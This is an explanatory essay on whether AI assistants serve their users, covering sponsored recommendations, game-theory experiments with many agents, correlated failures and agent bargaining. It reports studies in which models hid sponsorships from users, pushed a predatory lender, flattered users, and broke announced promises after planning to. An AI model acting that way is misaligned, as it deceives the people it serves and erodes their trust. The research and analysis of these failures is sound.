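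Most models had a high α and were somewhat sensitive to the user's cost, but their sensitivity to the commission was inconsistent. They seem to have followed a general instruction to favour the sponsor, doing so somewhat less when the price would hurt the user, without calculating what the sale was worth to the company.

Recommending the sponsored flight is not obviously disloyal, because the booking company set up the assistant and has a claim to be its principal. A human sales assistant also promotes what the shop wants to sell. Hiding the sponsorship is harder to defend. In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was less likely than most to recommend the expensive flight, left out the sponsorship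 almost every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times, so a user could not have detected the problem by checking those details.

Some of the advice could have done serious harm. When the sponsor was a predatory lender and the user's question made a loan relevant, GPT-5.1 recommended the lender 71 percent of the time.

Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. This helped with many of them, though often only partly, and GPT-5.1 still frequently recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. A company therefore can't assume that an assistant will be honest just because it was told to be. But the customers were simulated, and newer models may behave differently.

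### Advertising in assistants today

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers, that it labels them and keeps them visually separate, and that advertisers cannot see anyone's chats. OpenAI picks ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user reacted to earlier ads. It doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. In March the company said ads had not affected users' trust, but it gave no figures.

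If OpenAI keeps to these principles, the results from Wu and colleagues don't describe ChatGPT, because sponsors have no say in its answers. But OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly, reaching an annual revenue rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days, the company reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October ads were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

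New formats bring ads closer to the conversation. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been testing agents sponsored by businesses since September. In November, OpenAI reportedly removed a statement that ChatGPT selects product results independently and that partnerships don't influence them. The new text says that the results are not ads and explains how ChatGPT chooses them. AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* mentions the cynical reading that paid partnerships may now affect recommendations. The new wording doesn't prove that OpenAI changed how it selects results, but it removes a promise that users could have held the company to.

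Ads will be harder to keep separate from answers when the assistant does the shopping. A dot, OpenAI's always-on agent, may suggest a purchase that nobody searched for. With no page of results to put an ad beside, a sponsor would have to influence the suggestion itself. In Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*, OpenAI said that it doesn't use information from dots to target ads and is concentrating on the product before it considers ads there.

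Microsoft has carried ads in Copilot since 2023 and Perplexity has experimented with them since 2024, while Anthropic says it has no plans for them, according to The Standard's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising*. Google is considering ads in Gemini. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a Google DeepMind job advertisement for someone to design these ads and software that recognises from a conversation when a user is interested in a product. TecnoAndroid's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* reports that Google changed the job title but not the duties after the journalists got in touch. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had said in January that there were no plans for ads in Gemini and that an assistant should be loyal to its user, according to iProfesional's *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*.

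Critics worry about political influence as well as shopping. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model might slant its political answers towards a party that has paid the company. It cites an analysis of 121 randomized trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot ads aimed at minors.

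### Making assistants loyal

One remedy is a legal duty to the user. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that assistants owe users no fiduciary duty, so one could favour an advertiser without telling anyone. It proposes that assistants act in the user's best interest, protect their privacy and disclose conflicts of interest. If disclosure isn't enough, the provider should remove the conflict or decline to provide the service. Lange's argument about fiduciaries offers a moral basis for such a duty.

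A duty of loyalty would deal better with hidden commissions than with sycophancy. A man who has just quarrelled with his brother may want to hear that he was right. The assistant should agree with him if loyalty means doing what he wants, but it may have to tell him to apologise if loyalty means serving his interests. Emotional dependence makes the choice harder, since a dependent user may be especially anxious for approval.

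Disclosure may also be a weak protection. Warning labels failed to stop flattery from influencing people, and the same could be true of a notice about a sponsor, though that experiment didn't include one. Removing the conflict would be safer. To enforce the duty, a regulator would need to detect bias, and one customer can't tell an honest recommendation from a paid one. The regulator could make the same request a hundred times with the sponsorship on and a hundred times with it off, then compare the answers, but it would need access to the company's system.

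Another remedy is to give people assistants that are independent of the platforms they use. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent to use it for them. The agent would have to identify itself and say whom it works for, and platforms could restrict it only to prevent a specific harm, using the least restrictive means that works. Such an agent could compare prices across shops, cancel forgotten subscriptions and ignore sponsored listings.

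This would weaken the large platforms, but an independent assistant still has a developer who needs an income. A small company with few subscribers might find commissions more tempting than a large one. Brands can also pay to influence what an assistant reads. AdExchanger describes a new Amazon product that lets them pay to affect relevant AI search results. Even someone who runs a model on their own computer may be flattered by it, because Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models that anyone can download.

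### When the user is the problem

Even if these remedies worked perfectly and every assistant served only its user, the assistant in Vallor's example would still have emptied the restaurant, because it was loyal to the couple. The man who quarrelled with his brother might decide, after calm reflection, that he is better off without an apology, and a loyal assistant would help him write a cutting letter. A duty of loyalty does not protect the brother, because he is not the assistant's user.

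Gabriel and colleagues therefore want limits on what an assistant may do to other people for its user. A common starting point is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has similarly argued that society should set broad limits and users should choose within them.

It is hard to say which harms to other people should count. If an assistant books the last appointment with a specialist, the next patient has to wait, but few people would call that wrong. Booking five appointments under invented names to keep the user's options open would be wrong. Exaggerating the user's symptoms to get an earlier date is somewhere in between, and many patients already do this themselves.

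Gabriel and colleagues suggest that rights can settle some of these cases without anyone having to weigh benefits. An assistant shouldn't find out where a user's former partner now lives, however much the user wants to know, because the former partner has a right to privacy. Rights are less helpful when a user wants to pay as little tax as the law allows. Nobody has a right to the tax the user legally avoids, but everyone who relies on public services has some interest in it. Such effects can also grow when millions of assistants give the same help.

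Professionals serve their clients within limits. A lawyer has to put the client's case as strongly as possible but may not lie to the court. Courts and legislatures developed those limits over a long time, whereas AI companies have written many of the limits on assistants themselves, often without explaining their choices. Gabriel and colleagues would rather base the rules on public deliberation, for instance among representative samples of citizens or the communities an assistant affects most.

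Rules set by public deliberation would have a better claim to legitimacy, but they could still be bad. A majority might decide that assistants should not help members of an unpopular religion find a place to worship, and an assistant that obeyed would favour society over its user. The rules would therefore need to protect some of the user's rights, even against a majority, as well as protecting other people from the user.

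## Can assistants that each serve their own user leave everyone worse off?

A rule against harming other people would not prevent the booking crash that Gabriel and Manzini describe, because each assistant makes only one honest booking and wrongs nobody. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how such outcomes arise. Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI agents produce them.

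### Two friends and one dinner

Gabriel and colleagues imagine two friends, Rita and Robert, who plan to eat together and have each asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. Suppose the town has one restaurant of each kind, and dinner together is worth 2 to whoever gets their favourite food and 1 to the other. If the assistants choose different places, the friends don't meet and both get 0.

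If both assistants choose the Japanese restaurant, neither can improve its user's evening by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. If Robert's assistant switched to Italian, Robert would eat by himself and get 0 instead of 1. Both choosing Italian is also an equilibrium, so the assistants can't work out where to book just from the equilibria.

Suppose the assistants can't communicate and each chooses at random. Let p be the probability that Rita's assistant picks Japanese. Robert's assistant can expect a payoff of p from picking Japanese and 2(1 − p) from picking Italian. If one were larger, the assistant would always pick that food, so it would choose at random only when they are equal. Solving p = 2(1 − p) gives p = 2/3. By the same reasoning, Robert's assistant picks Italian with probability 2/3. Both pick Japanese with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and both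 pick Italian with the same probability, so the friends meet on only 4 evenings in 9. Each can expect 2/3 from the evening, less than the 1 that either would get from always eating the other's favourite food together.

A shared coin toss would do much better. The friends would always meet, and each would get 2 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 1.5. But the assistants would have to agree to toss the coin and then stick to the result.

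Rita's assistant could also make a commitment, which means binding itself in advance to a course of action in a way that others can believe. It might book a table for two at the Japanese restaurant, pay a non-refundable deposit and send Robert's assistant the receipt. Robert's best response is then to go, so Rita gets 2 and he gets 1, which is still more than he would get on average if both assistants chose at random.

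Problems arise when every assistant can do this. Gabriel and colleagues expect the assistants that are most successful for their users to be those that commit fastest and most firmly, so developers have a reason to compete on speed and firmness. If both assistants pay their deposits at the same moment, the friends have tables at different restaurants and eat alone. In the game of chicken, the classic example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it and can still steer.

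Assistants that commit quickly also decide with less information. An assistant that commits at nine in the morning can't use what it learns at five, when Robert has a cold or a third friend wants to come. And if Rita's assistant is always slightly faster, she gets 2 every time and he gets 1. Neither of them knows that the assistants caused the pattern, so Robert may conclude that Rita no longer cares what he wants. This matters little for dinner. Gabriel and colleagues worry more about elected representatives who leave the details of a public budget to their assistants.

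A commitment only works if the other side believes it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three advanced models play six games over ten rounds, with each agent announcing its move before making it. Agents that broke their word had usually planned to do so before the announcement. The same model was always honest in one game and almost never honest in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which led to gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Two assistants from different companies may therefore exchange promises that they understand differently.

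### Ten assistants and a shared road

Rita and Robert prefer different restaurants, but both want to meet. In other situations, each assistant gains by not cooperating. Suppose ten households share a private road that needs repair, and an assistant manages each household's budget. Each assistant has 10 units and can pay them into a repair fund. Every unit in the fund produces benefits worth 3 units, which the households share equally. If all ten pay in everything, the 100 units produce benefits worth 300, or 30 per household. If nobody pays, each household keeps its 10.

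Each unit an assistant pays into the fund returns only 0.3 to its household, whatever the others do, so an assistant that considers only its own household's money does best by paying nothing. If one assistant pays nothing while the other nine pay in full, the fund grows from 90 to 270 and every household gets 27. The household that paid nothing also keeps its 10, so it ends up with 37. But if every assistant reasons this way, each household has 10 instead of the 30 it would have had if all had paid.

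This is a collective action problem, in which all do best if all cooperate but each gains by not cooperating. One generous assistant can't solve it. If three households pay and seven hold out, the three get 9 each, less than if nobody had paid. If four pay, they get 12 each, but the six holdouts get 22 each, so each of the four has a reason to stop paying.

People constantly face situations in which everyone ends up worse off if each person serves only their own interests, and they often find solutions. Some solutions are laws. For example, legal penalties deter shoppers from leaving without paying. Developers can build such rules into assistants, but a developer that left one out could offer its users an advantage, so Gabriel and colleagues want the same constraints and penalties for every provider. Many cases are too small or too varied for a law, like their example of whether to buy a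 ticket for the neighbourhood fireworks when you can see them well from the street.

In these cases people rely on reputation and norms. Someone who never pays for the road has to face the neighbours, and may feel bad even if nobody finds out. An assistant weakens both restraints, because the neighbours may not know who gave the instruction and the user may never learn that there was a choice. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many assistants sharing an online service that slows down when too many of them use it heavily. The assistants are anonymous to one another, cannot negotiate, and act too quickly and too often for their users to approve each step.

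Assistants won't necessarily be selfish. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of people who pay their share, and developers train it further to be considerate. Many users would also be embarrassed by an assistant that never paid for the road, so an assistant that does what its user expects may contribute. Experiments are needed to find out how assistants behave in such situations.

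### Do AI agents pay their share?

The collective-risk dilemma is a game designed to study how groups deal with threats such as climate change. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 of these games with five models. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys all their savings with a probability stated in the rules.

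If a group reaches the target by splitting the cost equally, each player pays 20 and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 36 on average when the risk of disaster is 10 percent, but 4 when it is 90 percent. Reaching the target is therefore worth the cost only when the risk is above 50 percent.

Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent. A very cautious player might pay even at 10 percent risk but has no reason to pay when there is no risk, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Luna did.

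The models may have been following a habit of paying a fair share without weighing what it achieved. When the researchers added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cut their payments at zero risk from 18 and 20 units to about 1 or less, but still paid about 20 at 10 percent risk. An assistant that knows it works for one user is probably closer to the models given this added instruction, so the habit gives only limited reassurance.

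Habits of this kind can waste money. Grok 4.20 paid about 35 of its 40 units and kept paying after the pool was full. They can also make a whole group fail when its members share the same habit. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in only 2 percent of games. Groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached it in 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents had paid exactly their share, which left no margin for a partner that stopped early.

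Agents can exhaust a shared resource even when saving it would be in their own interest. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model each managed electricity for a different user, and all drew on a common reserve that refilled over time. Each was told to keep its own supply running, and they couldn't communicate. They preserved the reserve as long as demand stayed within what it could replace. When demand exceeded this, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all drained it, and their own users later had worse service.

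The researchers calculated that selfish users who gave proper weight to the future would have kept the reserve going. The agents instead behaved like impatient users who care mostly about tonight. This differs from the repair fund, where the assistant that pays nothing does serve its household better.

### What happens when users copy success?

People can change their assistants, and they will tend to copy whatever works for others. Willis and colleagues simulated this with larger groups than earlier researchers had used. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write both selfish strategies and strategies meant to benefit the group for three games, then to turn each strategy into a short program. The programs could play without running the model again, so the researchers could run games with hundreds of players.

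In the imitation experiment, 512 simulated users each had a model and an attitude, selfish or collective. They played in groups of 4 or 64, and those who earned less tended to copy those who earned more. The researchers repeated this for 2,000 generations and measured the users' total earnings on a scale from the lowest possible (0 percent) to the highest (100 percent).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
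|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish assistants. Small groups did better, probably because some of them happened to contain only cooperative assistants and earned enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 almost never contains only cooperative assistants by chance.

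The games also change as the group grows. In the shared-fund game, each contribution is doubled and the group divides the result. With 4 players, a contributor gets back half of their own contribution. With 64 players they get back about 3 percent, so they give up very little by not contributing. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the models reason worse in large groups. But many real shared resources, such as a busy road or a popular website, work in much the same way.

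Having many users on one resource tends to hurt, but having many users may help if they can compare groups. Huynh and colleagues also simulated users copying successful models. With only six users, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. With 30 users, it favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share, at least when the risk of disaster was moderate or high. The groups sharing a pool always had six members, so only the number of people available to copy increased. In a failing group, the best-off member is the one who contributed least, so copying that member spreads the behaviour that made the group fail. Users who can look at other groups see that successful ones earn more.

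Willis and colleagues say their simulation shows where competition would push people, but isn't a forecast. It leaves out brand loyalty, the effort of switching and any discomfort at having a selfish assistant. Most people would also struggle to tell how much they had gained from their assistant's attitude.

### Fifty agents and two roads

Assistants can leave everyone worse off even when cooperating would require no sacrifice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini to choose between two identical roads every day. Each road took 20 minutes when empty, rising in proportion to its share of the traffic to 100 minutes if everyone used it. The best outcome is an even split, in which everyone takes 60 minutes.

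When the agents knew only their own recent travel times, nearly all of them switched roads together every morning, and the average journey took 96 minutes. A daily message naming the previous day's less crowded road cut this to 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same message and switch to that road, about 96 percent of the agents crowded onto the other road, which raised the average to 95 minutes.

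The warning failed because each agent expected the others to move to the emptier road and so stayed where it was. That road remained the emptier one, and the next day's message named it again. This continued for all 100 rounds in all ten runs, although the agents' own journey times repeatedly showed that they were on the slow road. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. Switching would cut that to 26.4 minutes if no one else switched.

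An agent that pursued its own user's interest would have switched, so this is neither an equilibrium nor a collective action problem. The agents failed both their users and the group. If each had tossed a coin, the average would have been about 61 minutes.

The same warning pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same direction, but it added only 3 to 5 minutes and never locked the agents onto one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut the average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its normal reasoning setting, locked onto one road in every run, even without the warning, so better models don't reliably solve the problem.

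In twelve groups of 20 people, the average journey took about 62 minutes whether or not the message included the warning. Some people usually followed the tip, others usually avoided it, and most kept to their habits, so the roads stayed balanced without anyone organising it. Of 100 GPT agents that got the warning, 98 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people.

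The researchers also put people and agents into the same groups of 20, all with the warning.

| Agents in the group | Agents' average time | People's average time | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes |

With 15 agents, people chose the road the agents avoided 91 percent of the time, and did so more as the game went on. They didn't need to understand why it was empty. They guessed that about two thirds of the players were AI, whether the real share was 25, 50 or 75 percent. Because people adjusted, the group average stayed well below the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but that average hides how badly the agents did. If those agents had been driving for clients, the people who delegated would have done worse than the people who didn't.

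Ezaki and colleagues told every agent to consider how others might react to the message, which may have encouraged second-guessing. They also found that the warning could help if only some agents received it. When 5 of 20 agents saw the warning and the rest saw the previous day's travel times, the average travel time was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody saw the warning and 95 when everybody did. A traffic service could therefore send different messages to different assistants, though drivers might object to being deliberately given different advice.

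### Why copies of a model choose alike

Unlike fifty human drivers, fifty assistants may all be copies of one program. Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar models "algorithmic monoculture". *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 language models with 301 American adults on open-ended tasks such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, others tried to match a partner they couldn't talk to, and the rest tried to give a different answer from their partner's.

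Two people who simply named something gave the same answer 14 percent of the time, while two copies of one model did so 58 percent of the time. When the aim was to match, the models succeeded 72 percent of the time and people 31 percent. When the aim was to differ, copies of the same model still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

This similarity could help Rita and Robert, because two copies of one model are more likely to choose the same restaurant without communicating. On the two roads, where the aim is to differ, it is a serious disadvantage. In the extreme case, two copies that always give the same answer to the same request will always fail to differ, however well each understands the task. Many of the models in the experiment correctly explained that they should choose something obscure, then chose the same obscure thing.

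Players could avoid most matches by choosing at random. Two players who each pick randomly from 100 cities match, on average, only once in 100 attempts. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, but they improved when the researchers told them to write a long list of answers first and pick one from it. Pairing different models also helped, cutting matches from 27 to 9 percent. Those pairs still matched more often than people did, perhaps because the models learned from much of the same text.

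Using several models is therefore a partial remedy, and its failures can be hard to foresee. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated a market with 15 trading agents. When all of them ran on the Mistral model, every order they placed after a certain announcement was to buy. When all ran on Qwen, every order after the same announcement was to sell. Agents split among three models rarely all traded in the same direction. But when the researchers reworded a different announcement, about layoffs, the Mistral agents' share of the orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 percent, although they still made up a third of the agents. A market whose traders use different models may therefore lose its diversity when an announcement's wording prompts mainly the agents on one model to trade. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may be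 different with current ones.

More capable models may agree more often. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross and So (2026) found that better models made more closely correlated decisions in simulated markets. Adding more agents made the market safer when the models' shared reasoning was right, but riskier when they shared false information. An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time is better for its user than one that is right 90 percent of the time, but if a million assistants make the same mistake on the same day, their errors don't cancel out.

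All of this can happen without agents copying one another. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite an experiment in which AI agents relied more on their own information, and followed the crowd less, than the financial professionals in an earlier study. But copies of the same agent will still reach the same conclusion, even if each ignores the others.

### Feedback that speeds itself up

On 6 May 2010, American share prices began to fall steeply at 2.32 p.m. Fifteen minutes later, about a trillion dollars of market value had disappeared, and most of it returned within another twenty minutes. Gabriel and colleagues use this "flash crash" to show how interacting programs can produce a runaway process, in which each step makes the next one larger.

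The programs were far simpler than today's assistants. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the American regulators' findings, a trader wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to share prices to protect an existing investment. The trader used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

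That rule contains a feedback loop. Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. If the buyers quickly resell them, the volume might rise to 150,000, and the program then sells 13,500. Heavy trading normally suggests plenty of buyers, but here it partly reflected traders reselling what they had just bought. A falling price would have made a human seller hesitate, but the program had no instruction to consider the price. It sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, as prices collapsed, according to a passage from the regulators' report reproduced by Mother Jones (2010).

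At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the trader's program went on selling until 2.51, by then into a rising market. So the pause worked without stopping the program that had set off the slide, apparently by giving everyone else enough time to notice that the price was too low.

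Regulators later extended the idea to individual shares with rules called circuit breakers. Under rules approved that June, every American exchange had to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Regulators found no market manipulation, and the program had done exactly what its user asked. AI assistants could start similar loops outside financial markets. Suppose thousands of assistants that manage household savings read a rumour one night that a bank is in trouble. If the bank is sound and everyone stays, everyone's money is safe. If enough customers leave, the bank fails, and anyone who stayed loses out. Both outcomes are equilibria, and each withdrawal makes leaving look wiser to the remaining assistants. People have set off bank runs for centuries, but assistants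 could start one while their users are asleep.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar loop in energy trading. Trading programs react to a burst of enthusiasm for an asset, news sites report that the asset is popular, and the reports bring in more buyers. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI agents in a simulated market showed familiar human habits that can inflate bubbles, but acted on their expectations more consistently than people do. Human hesitation may help limit bubbles, and trading through assistants could remove that limit.

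An exchange can easily build in a circuit breaker because one operator can stop all the trading. No single operator controls every assistant that might withdraw savings, and a developer that paused only its own would leave its users last in the queue. The bank could slow withdrawals itself, and for now some assistants have confirmation steps that also slow them. OpenAI's dots, for example, can't make a payment until the user confirms it. That protection would be lost if users found the confirmations tedious and developers removed them.

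Gabriel and colleagues also warn of tipping points, where a small change destroys cooperation and restoring it takes a much larger one. The road game recovered more easily. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with plain travel times after 30 rounds, almost all the agents switched to the other road, but within a few days the average journey had fallen to around 70 minutes. The agents had no grudges and no lost trust in one another, so nothing prevented a recovery. People who have watched their neighbours stop paying for the road may be slower to start paying again.

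### From games to deployed assistants

The games leave out much of what would shape an assistant's behaviour in ordinary use. An assistant knows its user's calendar, budget and tastes, so fifty copies would face different requests. This should make their choices more varied, and Ballestero and colleagues did find fewer matches when they gave the models different personal backgrounds. But personal details make choices less alike only if they affect the decision, and the agents on the two roads behaved almost identically despite having different travel histories and degrees of impatience.

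Real environments also respond to what assistants do. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which all the agents favoured the same choices on the first day, as theory predicts. Whether they kept agreeing depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded, not on which models the agents used. A popular restaurant can similarly raise its prices or stop taking bookings, but nobody could charge a toll in the two-road example.

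Most of the agents couldn't talk to each other, consult their users or make binding agreements, all of which might have helped them cooperate. But the agents knew the rules and the payoffs. An assistant that books a doctor's appointment has no way to know how many other assistants want the same slot, or how much the delay harms someone else.

The results also depend heavily on the model and the wording. Most of the experiments used small, cheap models. Huynh and colleagues chose theirs because companies plausibly use such models to run large numbers of agents, though a personal assistant might run on something better. One extra sentence in the prompt added half an hour to the average journey with one model and a few minutes with another, so we can't expect the averages of 80 and 44 minutes to recur on a real road. But real assistants will also read traffic alerts, price warnings and news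 written for everyone, and these experiments are good evidence that such messages can lead programs that never communicate to make similar choices.

Researchers sometimes use groups of AI agents to stand in for groups of people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that AI groups could reproduce some human groups' overall level of cooperation while the individual agents behaved quite differently from individual people. A result that holds for people may therefore not hold for their assistants, even when the two groups show similar overall cooperation.

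Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' data-gathering programs, which downloaded so much from some small code-hosting websites that the sites went offline. Each program was collecting text for its own company, but the result resembled a deliberate attack. This example shows that the problem is real, but the programs worked for companies rather than individual users, so it doesn't show how common the problem will be among personal assistants.

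The businesses that receive the requests would be best placed to observe the problem. A ticket seller or booking site can see ten thousand requests arrive in the same minute, while each user sees only that the page won't load. The business would need agents to identify themselves, as Pattison and colleagues propose, to learn how many of the requests came from assistants. It would also need to know which model each agent runs on to tell whether the same few models sent them.

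## Can assistants help people cooperate better than they do on their own?

The ten households on the shared road would all gain if everyone paid for repairs, but somebody would have to visit each neighbour, agree on a sum and make sure nobody backs out. People often leave such problems alone because the arranging takes more time and effort than the result is worth. Assistants could reduce that work to almost nothing, so some people expect them to solve many of these problems, though they could also make them worse.

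### Making bargains cheap

Suppose a bar earns an extra $50 a night by playing music on its terrace, and the woman next door would put up with the noise for $30. If she has a right to quiet, the bar can pay her $40 and both are $10 better off. But if finding her, haggling and writing down the terms costs more than $20, no deal can benefit both of them, and the town will probably ban the music or allow it for everyone. Economists call the costs of making a deal transaction costs, and Ronald Coase argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if these costs were low enough.

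Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the fullest case that AI agents could make bargaining easier. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A delivery truck's agent would see a charge for entering a street where a child has asthma, then pay it or choose another route. If a neighbour went into labour, everyone's agents would drop the charge for her. The agents of 10,000 residents could also agree on one price for letting a factory pollute more, a deal that residents today would struggle to organise.

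A single homeowner who demands an absurd price could block a deal that everyone else wants. To prevent this, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept from a developer, and software turns the figures into one offer with the same payment for all. He argues that exaggerating doesn't help homeowners, because it might make the deal fail and won't raise their payment.

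The owner who asks for the most can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose nine of ten owners would accept $5,000, the tenth wants $20,000 and the developer can afford $30,000 each. The lowest common payment that satisfies everyone is $20,000. If the tenth owner claims to need $29,000, the deal still goes through and he gets $9,000 more. Krier would also charge a fee to people who keep naming extreme prices, and make groups that block a project compensate those who lose out as a result, such as future tenants. These measures might work, but the owners they target are unlikely to accept them voluntarily, so somebody would need the power to impose them.

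Easier bargaining can also create new problems. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting easier, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They regard the net effect as an open empirical question. A commenter on Krier's essay gave the example of job applications. Applicants can now tailor them with almost no effort, so a tailored application no longer shows that someone wants the job.

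Evidence from agent marketplaces is still thin. In April 2026 Anthropic published Project Deal, a marketplace experiment run by its Claude models. Pattison and colleagues cite it among early studies in which weaker agents predictably lost out to stronger ones. Those results concern who gets the larger share, not whether agents complete more worthwhile deals than people would. Researchers could test this by recording what each item is worth to its buyer and seller, having half the pairs bargain for themselves and half use agents, and comparing the total gains. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a planned trial, partly inspired by Krier, in which agents will propose dinners and negotiate community decisions for people at an event.

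### What people may not want to bargain over

People may not want their assistants to reveal what they care about. Any delivery company could infer from a high clean-air charge that someone on the street may be ill, and a seller who learns the most a buyer would pay can charge exactly that. Krier proposes cryptographic methods that let agents use facts about a person without showing the data. These could protect a medical record, but the price a person sets would still reveal how much they care. Pooling a street's charges would hide which household objects most.

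Another of Krier's examples shows how hard it could be to refuse. A health insurer's agent looks at what a customer eats and offers a discount if the customer's own agent discourages sugary food. As he says, this is more precise than a sugar tax, but a customer who keeps their shopping private has to pay more than one who doesn't, even if both eat the same things.

The outcome of bargaining also depends on what each side starts with. If the bar had the right to play music, the woman next door would have to pay at least $50 to stop it, and quiet is worth only $30 to her. The music plays in both cases, but in this one she is paid nothing. Krier calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional question and would leave it to existing law and elected governments. He also accepts that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. By the same logic, trucks could end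 up on the streets where families most need the money, even though the pollution makes the children there just as ill.

Krier suggests vouchers so that everyone can afford an agent, and perhaps a basic allowance of computing power. This would help people who couldn't otherwise bargain at all. But vouchers don't remove inequality in bargaining power, because a person with no savings can't easily turn down a bad offer, however good their agent is.

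Some people would not give up certain things for any amount of money. Krier would settle questions of community values, such as neighbourhood character, by equal votes rather than by payment. Yet when he discusses a developer who wants to put up an ugly building, he calls it "a simple matter of economics" and has the residents name a price. Either method is defensible, but they can produce different results, so people would have to choose one before the agents began. Krier leaves engineered pathogens and similar dangers to the state, not the market.

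### Promises that other assistants can check

Some coordination problems can be solved without money or promises. On the two identical roads, for example, a service that knew who was travelling could assign 25 of the 50 drivers to each. A driver who switched would be one of 26 on the other road and take 61.6 minutes instead of 60, so nobody would have a reason to disobey. Krier has this kind of coordination in mind when he describes agents that act on shared signals. It requires little private information and no sacrifice, so it is one of the easiest gains to achieve.

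The repair fund is harder because each household gains by not paying. A trusted third party could hold the payments, release them if all ten households pay in full, and otherwise return them. A household that refuses then ends up with 10 instead of 30, so it no longer gains from the others' payments. But any household can still block the repair, and might demand extra money to agree.

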